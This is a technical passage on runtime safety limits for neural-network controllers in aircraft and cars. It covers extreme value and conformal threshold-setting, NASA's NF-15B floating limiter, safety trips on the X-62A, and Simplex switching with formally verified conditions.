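P(X − t > x, given X > t) ≈ (1 + γx/σ)^(−1/γ)

Here X is an output, σ sets the scale of the excesses, and γ sets the shape of the tail. If γ is negative, the outputs cannot exceed t − σ/γ. If γ is zero, the tail falls off exponentially. If γ is positive, the tail falls off more slowly, so very large values are much more likely.

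Let N be the number of recorded outputs and Nt the number above t. The chance that an output exceeds a limit z is the share above t, Nt/N, multiplied by the chance that such an output also exceeds z. Setting this product equal to the acceptable probability q and solving for z gives

z = t + (σ/γ)((qN/Nt)^(−γ) − 1)

For γ = 0 the formula becomes z = t − σ ln(qN/Nt).

Suppose N = 100,000, Nt = 2,000, t = 4.0 and σ = 0.5, and the engineers accept one exceedance per million commands. Then qN/Nt is 0.00005. At 50 commands a second, a million commands take 20,000 seconds, so a healthy network would exceed the limit about once every 5.6 hours.

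That is far too often for most aircraft. Hübener and colleagues aimed for one false trip in ten million flight hours. If every exceedance caused a trip, q would have to be about 5.6 × 10⁻¹³. The table gives the limit for both rates.

| γ | z for one exceedance in 5.6 hours | z for one exceedance in ten million hours |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 7.1 | 8.6 |
| 0 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.2 | 19.6 | 324.5 |

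The record covers only 33 minutes of operation, and the limit depends more on γ the further we extrapolate beyond that. In the right-hand column, a small change in γ raises the limit from 16 to over 300.

γ has to be estimated, and *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) gives a formula for the estimate's uncertainty in large samples. With 2,000 independent excesses and an estimate of 0.1, the 95% confidence interval for γ runs from about 0.05 to 0.15. If σ is held at 0.5, the one-in-a-million limit ranges from 10.4 to 15.4 across that interval.

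The choice of t adds to the uncertainty. If t is too high, few excesses remain for the fit, and if it is too low, ordinary outputs distort the tail estimate. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways of choosing it. They consider it inappropriate to keep a fixed percentage of the data, because the share kept should shrink as the sample grows. Siffer and colleagues used such a rule, setting t at the 98% quantile, as this example does.

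A fitted distribution with a negative γ has a maximum. In the example, γ = −0.1 gives a maximum of 9.0. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) uses this maximum to estimate a system's worst case, and notes that no finite bound exists if γ is zero or more. However, a fitted maximum is weak evidence that the network cannot exceed it. Belzile and Davison point out that fits to data from a normal distribution usually give a negative γ, although a normal distribution has no maximum.

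Siffer and colleagues turned this method into an algorithm that updates its limit as data arrive. It calculates a first limit from about 1,000 values and flags later values above it. When a value falls between t and the limit, the algorithm adds it to the fit and recalculates the limit. A second version first subtracts a moving average to follow gradual changes. The team tested the algorithms on internet traffic, satellite measurements and share prices. In the traffic data, the first version caught 86% of the labelled attack traffic with a false positive rate below 4%.

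Updating a safety limit is risky. If a faulty network's outputs grow slowly, each new peak just below the limit can raise it, so the limit rises along with the fault. In the satellite data, the upper limit also stayed high after the signal changed, because the algorithm still included the earlier peaks.

More recent work applies extreme value theory to control. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to account for rare extremes while the controller is still being developed. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) proposes using it to set alarm thresholds on the difference between a model's predictions and the plant's measured behaviour. The paper calls the result "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee".

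### When the assumptions fail

The basic calculation treats the outputs as independent, but successive commands from a controller are usually similar. Suppose the monitor trips after three consecutive exceedances. If each command had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the limit, three exceedances in a row would occur about once in 600 million years. But a manoeuvre that pushes the command over the limit may hold it there for 20 steps. An average of one exceedance per million commands then means one burst, and therefore one trip, about every 110 hours.

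Bursts also reduce the evidence, because 2,000 excesses in bursts of 20 amount to only about 100 separate events. The 95% interval for γ widens to roughly −0.1 to 0.3, and the one-in-a-million limit could be anywhere from 7 to 35. Statisticians often keep only the largest value in each burst, which gives an interval that better reflects the uncertainty but leaves less data for the fit.

The method also assumes that conditions stay the same. Belzile and Davison used only July to September data in their analysis of rainfall in Padua because the pattern changes with the seasons. A network's behaviour can change within a day. In the taxiing simulations of He and colleagues, the success rate at 40 feet was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Earlier images were darker than the training images, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's shadow was in view. Outputs from late morning would therefore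 be of little use in setting a limit for the afternoon.

Finally, the record has to include the kind of event that produces the extremes. Outputs recorded on healthy hardware give no information about the effects of a flipped bit. No choice of γ corrects this, because the tail fitted to them describes a different process.

The data may also lack legitimate extremes. If the recorded drives of a car contain no emergency stops, a statistical limit on braking might be −4 m/s². The monitor would then block the −6 m/s² that the car needs when a child runs into the road.

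### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction is another statistical way to set thresholds, and it assumes no particular shape for the tail. It ranks a new case among recorded ones. Its guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. Engineers usually treat each whole run or flight as one case, so successive commands within a run need not be independent.

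*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated test of a warning system for test pilots. A simulated pilot moved the rudder sharply one way and then the other in an aircraft whose exact characteristics were uncertain. The team defined a run as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, and wanted an alert 0.25 seconds beforehand. They simulated aircraft with randomly chosen characteristics until they had 50 unsafe runs. They then scored each unsafe run on its state 0.25 seconds before it reached the limit, giving a low score if that state resembled other unsafe runs more than safe ones.

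To miss at most 10% of unsafe runs, the monitor uses the 46th lowest of the 50 scores as its threshold and alerts at any score at or below it. A new unsafe run is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has at least a 46 in 51 chance, or about 90%, of scoring at or below the threshold. In tests with ten sets of training data, the average share of missed runs stayed below the chosen rate.

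The sample size limits how strict the guarantee can be. With 50 unsafe runs, the lowest miss rate that this ranking can guarantee is 1 in 51, or about 2%. Guaranteeing 1 in 1,000 would require 999 unsafe runs. A simulator can produce them, but the guarantee then applies to the simulated aircraft, and it holds for a real aircraft only if the simulator represents that aircraft well.

Other monitors apply the same idea to successful runs to limit false alarms. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does this for robots controlled by networks that combine camera images with written instructions. Its guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which holds only approximately when the robot performs a task not in the calibration data.

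In the flight study, statistics determined when the monitor alerted, but the 0.5 g limit was supplied as an input. If the structure could tolerate only 0.4 g, that limit would be too high, even though the monitor would still achieve its stated miss rate for it.

### False trips and missed faults

A limit based on recorded outputs does not establish safety. Building a dike higher than almost every wave protects the land behind it, but raising a limit on commands reduces protection because the limiter lets more through. Extreme value theory estimates how large a network's outputs usually get without using any information about what those outputs do to the plant. It therefore cannot identify everyday commands that are harmful in some states, or commands that would be harmless but have never occurred.

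Recorded outputs are still useful for predicting false trips. In the earlier example with γ = 0, raising the limit from 9.0 to 12.5 reduces exceedances by a healthy network from about one in 6 hours to one in 6,700 hours, but the monitor no longer catches faulty commands between those values. The higher limit is acceptable if harm starts at 15 and the margins add up to 2, but if harm starts at 10, it lets through harmful commands between 10 and 12.5.

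The hazard analysis gives the highest limit that is safe, and the recorded outputs give the lowest limit that is practical. If the lowest practical limit is above the highest safe one, no fixed limit is both safe and practical, and the engineers have to change the network, the plant or the check itself.

A better check can reduce both kinds of error. He and colleagues studied dirt on the taxiing aircraft's camera lens. Disconnecting the network whenever a monitor detected a spot of a certain size would cause many false alarms, because dirt in most parts of the image had little effect. The team mapped the areas where a spot caused failures, mainly near the horizon and the front wheel, so that the monitor could give more weight to dirt there.

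The monitor can also return no verdict. In *Formal Safety Envelopes for Provably Accurate State Classification by Data-Driven Flight Models*, Cruz-Camacho, Amer and colleagues used vibration sensors on a wing in a wind tunnel to detect stall. Their classifier outputs "stall", "no stall" or "uncertain", and requiring more confidence makes "uncertain" more common. The designer must decide what the aircraft should do when the output is "uncertain". The stated confidence holds only if the sensor data follow the normal distributions the method assumes.

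*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) chooses an alarm threshold for robot control by testing candidates on recorded successes and failures. A candidate passes if it keeps the false-alarm rate in successful runs below a set limit and catches at least a required share of failures in time. The method selects the passing candidate that catches the most failures in time, or none if no candidate passes.

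## What happened when limited neural networks flew real aircraft?

NASA faced the conflict between a safe limit and a practical one when it connected neural networks to the flight controls of an NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter. The Intelligent Flight Control System flew at the Dryden Flight Research Center in California, and its networks were meant to help a pilot keep control after damage or a failure. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* gives the example of an aircraft without a neural network that went out of control in 1984 after its wing sweep changed without a matching transfer of fuel. The change in stability was too large for its control system.

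### A network on a single processor

In the NF-15B, a reference model converts the pilot's stick movements into the response the aircraft should have. The control laws then use a simplified model of the aircraft to calculate which control-surface movements would produce that response. If the aircraft responds differently, the networks add corrections to the commands.

Pitch, roll and yaw each have a small network of their own. It multiplies each of its inputs, such as the pitch command or the tracking error, by an adjustable weight and adds up the results. The weights change during flight, 80 times a second, according to the rule

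Ẇ = −G(UB + L|U|W)

W stands for the weights, U for the error between the desired and actual response, and B for the inputs. G sets the speed of learning, and L pulls the weights back towards zero to limit their growth. The engineers also capped the weights and gave the learning rule a dead zone, a range of small errors that it ignores. They set the dead zone at 120% of the errors they observed during moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator, with no aircraft failures simulated.

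The flight computers had four redundant channels, but the networks ran on a single research processor without a backup. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, explain that this made the hardware and software simpler but riskier. A proof shows that the learning algorithm keeps the weights and the tracking error bounded, but it does not cover a processor fault. The team considered a hardover the most likely form of a worst-case failure. It therefore equipped the redundant flight computers with safety monitors that could disconnect the networks and return the aircraft to its conventional control laws.

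### Fixed limits and simulated hardovers

The first monitor compared the aircraft's state with fixed limits. Pilots selected one of two envelopes on a cockpit display before each test, and the monitor tripped if the aircraft crossed any limit. The main limits were as follows.

| Quantity | Narrow envelope | Wide envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | −4° to 12° | −4° to 12° |
| Sideslip angle | ±5° | ±5° |
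| Bank angle | ±90° | ±180° |
| Pitch rate | ±45°/s | ±60°/s |
| Roll rate | ±75°/s | ±300°/s |
| Yaw rate | ±15°/s | ±60°/s |
| Normal acceleration | −1 to 2.1 g | −2 to 5 g |
| Lateral acceleration | ±0.5 g | ±1 g |
| Mach number | 0.55 to 0.95 | 0.55 to 0.95 |
| Altitude | 15,000 to 35,000 ft | 15,000 to 35,000 ft |

Normal acceleration acts roughly at right angles to the wings, and lateral acceleration sideways. The monitor also checked air pressure due to speed, the positions of the stick, pedals and throttle, and switches such as the flap switch. The wide envelope's bank limit of ±180° can never cause a trip, because it includes every possible bank angle.

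The pilots also required that whenever the monitor disconnected the networks, the resulting jolt would change normal acceleration by no more than 2 g, and lateral acceleration by no more than 0.5 g, from steady flight.

In simulation, the fixed limits failed to meet this requirement. When Larson and colleagues injected a nose-up hardover, the monitor tripped at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. (The table of limits gives 5 g for the wide envelope, but the description of the test gives 6 g.) In a second simulation, with a roll hardover, the monitor never tripped because the lateral acceleration stayed below its limit. The team judged both responses unacceptable. The wide envelope permits 1 g of lateral acceleration, twice the change that the pilots would accept, so a response can be unacceptable to them without tripping the monitor.

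Lowering the normal acceleration limit enough to stop a hardover in time would have disconnected the networks during ordinary turns. Level flight is at 1 g, so the pilots' rule allows a peak of 3 g, but the test plan included turns at 4 g.

### How the floating limiter works

The solution was to monitor the networks' commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. A team at West Virginia University had designed such a monitor for the project. Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, first considered 36 signals, including tracking errors, network outputs, weights and their rates of change. In simulations, any of these could be the first to show a problem. One failure showed up in the network's output but not in the sum of its weights, and another showed up only in the sum. The team cut the list to six signals,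 the tracking error and network output in each axis, because a simpler monitor was easier to validate, and accepted that detection might take longer or that tighter settings might cause more false alarms.

The limiter places a moving window around each network's command. Inside the window, the command may change as fast as the actuators can move. The window tries to stay centred on the command, but it can follow only at a limited speed, called the drift rate. In Napolitano and colleagues' version, the upper edge at each step is

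upper edge = min(command + Δ, previous upper edge + drift rate × time step)

where Δ is the distance from the command to the edge of a centred window. The lower edge works the same way in the other direction. A command that moves back and forth stays inside the window, while one that persists in a single direction soon reaches the edge.

When this happens, the limiter immediately clamps the command to the edge, starts a persistence counter, and sends a signal that stops the network's learning. The clamp keeps the aircraft from receiving the full correction, so the tracking error remains, and without the signal the network might keep changing its weights in response. If the command is still at the edge when the persistence time runs out, the monitor trips.

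Like other rate checks, the window misses slow drift, so Napolitano and colleagues added a fixed outer range. On the NF-15B, a value outside this range caused a trip.

The team wanted a tight limiter before any simulated failure, when the networks had little to correct, and a looser one afterwards. It used one drift rate at the start, another for the 3 seconds after the failure, and a third from then on. The table shows the settings NASA used when a failure froze a tail surface at its normal position. The networks command angular accelerations, which are in degrees per second squared, so the drift rates are in degrees per second cubed.

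| Setting | Roll | Pitch | Yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ (°/s²) | 200 | 52 | 0.10 |
| Initial drift rate (°/s³) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Drift rate for 3 s after the failure (°/s³) | 150 | 50 | 0.03 |
| Final drift rate (°/s³) | 500 | 90 | 0.01 |
| Persistence time (s) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Outer range (°/s²) | 775 | 300 | 0.2 |

Suppose the pitch network's command is zero until a failure makes it jump to 300. The limiter lets through about 52, and the edge moves by only another 0.1 in the 0.10 seconds before the trip. At the final drift rate of 90, the edge would move by 9 in that time, so the flight computers would receive at most 61 before the trip. A command that rose at slightly less than 90°/s³ would never touch the edge, but it would reach the outer range in a little over 3 seconds.

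The floating limiter reduced the peak acceleration in the simulated hardovers to about 2.3 g. It also prevented the pilot from pulling the stick back faster than the drift rate allowed. Larson and colleagues considered this a reasonable compromise, because normal manoeuvres such as gradually tightening turns were still possible.

### Tuning against structural loads

A low peak acceleration does not guarantee that every part of the airframe can bear the load. The engineers therefore tuned the limiter in a simulator that also calculated structural loads. The simulated aircraft flew full rolls at 1 g, turns at 4 g and rapid reversals of roll at 3 g. The team inserted one hardover in each run, half a second later than in the run before, until they reached the end of the manoeuvre. A 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs.

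The load at every measured point had to stay below 80% of the design limit load, the greatest load the structure is designed to meet in service. The remaining 20% allowed for errors in the loads model and uncertainty about the adaptive controller. If a hardover took any load above 80%, the team did not fly that test condition unless further analysis showed that the simulated stick movements had contributed. In that case, the team repeated the simulation with stick movements recorded from a human pilot, and cleared the condition if the loads stayed below 80%.

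Two of the simulated hardovers, both starting from steady flight at 1 g, had these results.

| Simulated failure before the hardover | Peak without the limiter | Peak with the limiter | Forward fuselage load without the limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canards respond the wrong way | 11 g | 2.5 g | Over 200% of design limit |
| Tail surface frozen | 8.5 g | 2.5 g | Over 150% of design limit |

With the limiter, normal acceleration changed by 1.5 g and lateral acceleration by less than 0.25 g, both within the pilots' requirement. Fuselage loads stayed well below the 80% mark.

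The limiter sometimes tripped too readily. In simulations of the most severe failures, it disconnected the network within a few time steps of engagement or mid-manoeuvre. The pitch limit, which had the shortest persistence time, was usually responsible. Larson and colleagues replaced the programmed stick movements with ones recorded from a human pilot, who compensated for the aircraft's reduced stability. The tests then passed, but partly because the pilot's skill kept the limiter from tripping.

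All of these hardovers took place in simulation, so how much they reveal about the aircraft depends on the simulator's accuracy. The flight evidence on that is mixed. When Larson and colleagues fed the stick and pedal movements from a flight with a frozen tail surface into the simulator, its motions matched the real ones well. Only the yaw network's output, which was very small, differed noticeably. However, Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, notes in the slide presentation *F-15 IFCS* that the aircraft was more stable in flight than the aerodynamic model predicted. He also reports that the only safety disconnections observed in flight followed very aggressive pilot inputs. On that evidence, the flights tested how the limiter behaves during hard manoeuvring, but not how well it stops a real hardover.

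### Flights with a frozen tail surface

In early 2006, NASA began evaluating the adaptive system in flight with simulated failures. In the first type of failure, the flight computers held the left stabilator at a fixed angle. The stabilators are the movable tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. With one stabilator fixed, moving the stick forwards or backwards produced only half the expected pitching force, and the aircraft rolled faster than it pitched.

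In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) asked two test pilots to fly in close formation with another aircraft. The pilots rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Without a failure, both gave a 2 for holding a precise position. The table shows their ratings for the same task with the failure. Pilot B rated pitch and roll separately when the networks were on.

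| Stabilator angle from its normal position | Pilot A, networks off | Pilot A, networks on | Pilot B, networks off | Pilot B, networks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 pitch, 7 roll |
| −2° | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 pitch, 7 roll |
| −4° | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 pitch, 4 roll |

The networks brought no consistent improvement. Pilot A reported a quicker pitch response in the −2° test, and measurements supported this. Unwanted roll from pitch inputs also fell by about 30% near the frequency at which the aircraft responded most strongly. Pilot B, however, encountered a pilot-induced oscillation in roll in the two tests that he rated 7. In such an oscillation, the pilot's corrections get out of step with the aircraft's response and sustain the motion they are meant to stop.

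Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the recorded weights into a mathematical model of the aircraft and traced the problem mainly to a weight that fed the roll command into the pitch correction. This weight reduced the unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled the aircraft, but it also distorted the roll response. A larger weight in the roll network would have restored a normal response. In the −2° test that weight stayed at −0.15, although its cap allowed −0.5, and the larger value had no apparent drawback in the model.

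The dead zone had stopped it from growing, because even during the oscillation the roll errors were too small for the learning rule to act on. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond, but could also have made it adapt to trivial errors. In pitch, one weight reached its cap, which may have prevented further improvement. Restrictions meant to prevent excessive learning thus also kept the networks from correcting a handling problem they had helped to cause.

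The comparison is limited because it included only two pilots, and they, like the networks, were learning. Pilot A's rating without the networks improved from 5 to 3 on a later attempt at the same failure. Both pilots had begun to move the stick diagonally without noticing, which cancelled some of the unwanted roll. This left the networks less to improve and changed the error signals they learned from.

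### Flights with reduced stability

The second type of simulated failure changed how the canards moved with the angle of attack, which made the aircraft less stable. Engineers set its severity with a multiplier, where 1 meant no change and more negative numbers meant less stability. Bosworth reports tests down to −1.75 without the networks, where the aircraft was barely stable, and down to −1.5 with them.

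The results were better than with the frozen stabilator. At −1.5 without the networks, an 18% fall in the strength of the pitch control loop would have made the aircraft unstable. With the networks on, it would have taken a 44% fall. The phase margin, which measures how much extra lag the loop can tolerate, rose from 17 to 46 degrees. The aircraft still did not follow the reference model closely enough to meet the project's goal.

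However, the weights did not settle, particularly after severe failures. The pilots ended each series of manoeuvres with a frequency sweep, moving the stick back and forth faster and faster. At −1.5, they repeated the sweep without resetting the networks. The weights kept changing, one reached its cap, and the loop gain increased. The higher gain brought the aircraft's response closer to the reference model but reduced the gain margin, and further increases could eventually have made the airframe vibrate.

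The learning rule used only the tracking error and did not measure the stability margin, so it could keep reducing the margin as long as tracking improved, and would respond only when oscillations appeared. Pilots would not normally fly a frequency sweep, but Bosworth notes that gusts or an abrupt evasive manoeuvre might affect the learning similarly. The floating limiter does not measure the strength of the control loop either, so it cannot detect a loss of stability directly, only the large or persistent commands that may follow.

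Larson and colleagues also saw four of the yaw network's weights keep growing throughout a simulator test without any failure. The weights remained much smaller than one, and disconnecting the network disturbed the aircraft very little, by at most 0.08 g sideways.

### Learned agents on the X-62A

The NF-15B's networks only added corrections to commands from other software. Learned programs known as agents have flown the X-62A VISTA directly. This modified F-16 is the aircraft on which Singletary and colleagues tested their filter with a human pilot. The Aviationist reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, in which agents from two research programmes flew combat manoeuvres against simulated opponents. According to Space Daily, four developers supplied agents for one of these programmes, Air Combat Evolution, run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

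The X-62A's protection system is much older than the agents. According to The Air Current, its "safety trips" were first proven in the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot on board. The US Air Force Test Pilot School, which operates the X-62A, did not change the system when it installed the agents. The safety trips are an example of the envelope protection monitor that Hobbs and colleagues analysed for Have Leash.

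Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better". The NF-15B simulations showed the same delay between a trip and its effect. Gray also said every test flight with the agents was classed as low risk, meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally.

The trips also speed up development, because the protection does not depend on the agent being correct. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said they let teams fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software in the Air Combat Evolution programme. In 2023, the programme's agents flew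 an aircraft in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it.

In a later campaign, announced in February 2026, an agent from the aircraft manufacturer Lockheed Martin carried out missile-evasion manoeuvres at more than 100 test points, according to The Aviationist. In April 2026, agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights.

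These flights show that learned agents can fly demanding manoeuvres in a real fighter with an independent monitor and a safety pilot on standby. They provide much less evidence about the monitor. Kohler reported in 2024 that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights, but this covers only disconnections by pilots, not by the automatic system. Neither that account nor Lockheed Martin's gives the number of automatic trips, in the dogfights or in the programme's other flights.

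Without those numbers, it is unclear why no accidents were reported. The agents may have stayed well inside the limits, or the monitor may have tripped often and worked each time. Some trips may also have been false alarms. A useful record would give the number of trips per flight hour, the limit that caused each one and how far the aircraft exceeded it.

The number of flights is also small. If 21 independent flights under the same conditions end without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 13% per flight at 95% confidence. The real risk was presumably much lower, given the aircraft's history and the pilots on board, but those reasons concern the protection around the agents rather than the agents' own record.

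The April 2026 campaign also tested new rules to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users. Kohler calls them "enhanced safety rules" in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* but does not report how often they intervened or whether the aircraft crossed any limit.

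## When must the limit change with the state of the system?

The floating limiter on the NF-15B moved its window with the network's recent commands, regardless of the aircraft's state. Many plants need a limit that depends on their state, because the same command can be harmless in one state and dangerous in another. The car approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s is an example simple enough to solve exactly.

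### Solving the car example

With full braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 33.3 m to stop. Suppose the limiter runs every 0.1 s and the brakes respond at once. Before letting an acceleration through, the limiter can check that the car could apply it for one step, then brake fully and still stop in time:

vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b) ≤ d

Here v is the speed, a the proposed acceleration, T the length of the step, b the braking strength and d the gap to the obstacle. The first two terms give the distance the car covers during the step, and the third gives the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 m/s, the largest a that satisfies this condition depends on the gap.

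| Gap | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|
| More than 36.01 m | +2 m/s² (the engine's limit) |
| 36 m | +1.96 m/s² |
| 35 m | −0.99 m/s² |
| 33.4 m | −5.80 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | −6 m/s² (full braking) |

The limit moves through its whole range within 2.7 m, which the car covers in less than 0.14 s. A fixed clamp can't replace it, because an upper limit of zero or more lets the car coast into the obstacle, while one below zero prevents the car from holding its speed even on an empty road.

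A reaction delay increases the gap the car needs. If the car coasts for 0.5 s before full braking takes effect, it needs another 10 m, or 43.3 m in total. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² during the delay, it covers 10.25 m, reaches 21 m/s and then needs 36.75 m to stop, for a total of 47 m. Running the limiter less often has a similar effect, because each command lasts longer. Lengthening the step to 0.6 s lowers the highest permitted acceleration at a gap of 36 m from +1.96 to −4.57 m/s².

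The result also depends on b. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop. A limiter still set for 6 m/s² may not command full braking until the gap is 33.3 m, in which case the car hits the obstacle at about 11.5 m/s.

### From one car to safe sets

The car's safe set contains every state in which the gap is at least v²/(2b), but few plants have a safe set that one short formula can describe. Engineers can search for a Lyapunov function, which never increases under a particular controller, and use one of its contours as a boundary that the plant will not cross. They can also calculate the set numerically on a grid of states. Both methods are hard to use with many variables, and the first often yields a set much smaller than the true one. A limiter based on this smaller set is safe but intervenes earlier than necessary.

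Another approach is to test one state at a time. Engineers choose a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, and the limiter simulates it from the current state. The state is safe if the simulated plant stays inside its state envelope and ends in a backup set, where it can remain indefinitely. In the backup set, a car can be standing still in a safe place, a fixed-wing aircraft can be circling, and a spacecraft can be coasting in a safe orbit.

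The main methods for enforcing a safe set are as follows.

| Method | Condition checked at each step | Required knowledge of the plant | Main cost | Assumption behind the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching (Simplex) | After this command, the fallback controller can still recover | A model of the next step and the region where the fallback works | Abrupt changes of control | The fallback works throughout that region |
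| Control barrier function | The plant does not approach the edge of the safe set too fast | Equations of motion and a function that describes the safe set | Finding a valid function | The equations are accurate, and a permitted command always satisfies the condition |
| Reachability analysis | None of the states the plant could reach is unsafe | Equations of motion and bounds on errors and disturbances | Heavy computation and early intervention | The bounds are correct |
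| Predictive filter | A plan exists that leads to the backup set | A model that is accurate for the length of the plan | Planning at every step | The plant can follow the stored plan |

All of them also need a good measurement of the state, and a faulty sensor can mislead any of them.

### Switching to a fallback controller

Before the network's command reaches the actuators, a Simplex monitor simulates its effect on the system for one step. If the resulting state is in the region from which the fallback can recover, the monitor passes the command on. Otherwise it switches to the fallback's command while the fallback can still recover.

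When the model is uncertain, the monitor can calculate all the states the plant might reach in the next step and require all of them to be recoverable. A cruder method shrinks the recoverable region by the furthest the plant could move in one step, and switches as soon as the plant leaves the smaller region.

F-16 fighters carry a system of this kind for human pilots, called Auto GCAS (Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System). Its only fallback manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g. The system continually predicts the path of this manoeuvre and takes control when the path comes too close to the terrain. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, and the system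 recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Pilots accept such a system only if it does not intervene until a collision is close. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

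In the original Simplex design, once the fallback takes over, it stays in control until someone re-enables the other controller. This latching avoids rapid switching, which wears out actuators and gives passengers a rough ride.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the network automatically, but only after the plant is well inside the edge of the recoverable region. It also retrains the network while the fallback is in control. The network still outputs commands, a simulation predicts each one's effect, and a learning algorithm penalises any that would have taken the plant out of the recoverable region. The penalties matter because networks trained only on a filter's corrections kept outputting unrecoverable commands.

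The team tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The fallback first brakes to a halt, so the rover is recoverable if its distance to the nearest obstacle is at least

0.2 m + v²/(2 × 1.6 m/s²) + 0.01 m

The first term is a safety distance, the second is the braking distance, and the third allows for parts of an obstacle that lie between two sensor beams. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, the total is 0.41 m. The network regains control only when the distance is at least 0.81 m, so several steps pass before it can trigger another switch.

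The monitor switched to the fallback in 456 of 10,000 runs from random starting points, and the fallback was in control for about 71,000 steps. The team then tested the network from 1,000 starting points without the fallback, ending a run when the network proposed an unrecoverable command.

| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After about 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable command | 100 | 8 |
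| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |

These updates helped more than continuing the original training for three million more samples, probably because they concentrated on situations in which the network had made mistakes. However, the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout. The network also still fails in 8 of 1,000 runs, so it needs the monitor.

In a second simulation, the network controlled an artificial pancreas, a device that doses insulin automatically. The fallback switches the pump off, because no command can remove insulin the patient has already received. A state is therefore recoverable if the patient's glucose will not fall below 4 mmol/L with the pump off. The team deliberately undertrained the network to see whether retraining would correct it. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. The guarantee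 covers only low glucose, since switching off the pump does not lower high glucose.

These examples rely on a known recoverable region. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) instead trained the switch that activates a six-rotor drone's fallback. The fallback cuts the motors and opens a parachute, so it can't hand control back, and every unnecessary switch ends a flight. Training applied a large penalty if the drone left its permitted area and a smaller, adjustable one for opening the parachute. Raising the parachute penalty makes the switch activate the fallback later. The switch uses a weighted sum of quantities such as velocity and distance to the boundary, rather than a deep network, because engineers can inspect and verify such a sum. But it only estimates the edge of the safe set from simulated flights, so it lacks the guarantee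 of a Simplex monitor with a proven recoverable region.

### A switching condition with a proof

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved a switching condition for a car following another on a single lane. The obstacle is now a moving car, and the worst case is that it brakes as hard as it can. For example, if both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the one in front can brake at 8 m/s², it can stop in 25 m. The car behind needs 33.3 m, so the gap must be at least 8.3 m, plus an allowance for reaction time. If the car in front is stationary and the car behind is still moving at the end of the step, their condition is the same as the earlier inequality, apart from an allowance for the length of the cars.

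The team wrote a mathematical model in which the other car may change its acceleration, within its limits, at any moment. The controlled car makes a decision at least once every T seconds and can always brake with a known minimum strength. KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of systems that combine software with physical motion, checked a proof that the cars never collide if they start in a state from which the rear car can still stop. The proof holds for trips of any length and for any values of the reaction time, braking strengths and other constants, within a few stated restrictions.

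A proof about a model does not cover a neural network that the model leaves out. ModelPlex, a companion method, addresses this by turning the model into a formula that software can evaluate at every step from the measured positions and speeds and the network's command. If the formula is true, the proof covers the command, regardless of how the network computed it.

The network in this study could choose to brake, accelerate or do neither. The team tested two ways of protecting it. A monitor replaced any forbidden choice with the fallback, which was to brake. A shield instead selected the permitted choice that the network rated highest, so it overrode the network less completely. The team ran 1,000 simulations in which the car ahead braked hard, all starting from states where a collision was avoidable. The network crashed in 996 of them on its own and in none with either the monitor or the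 shield.

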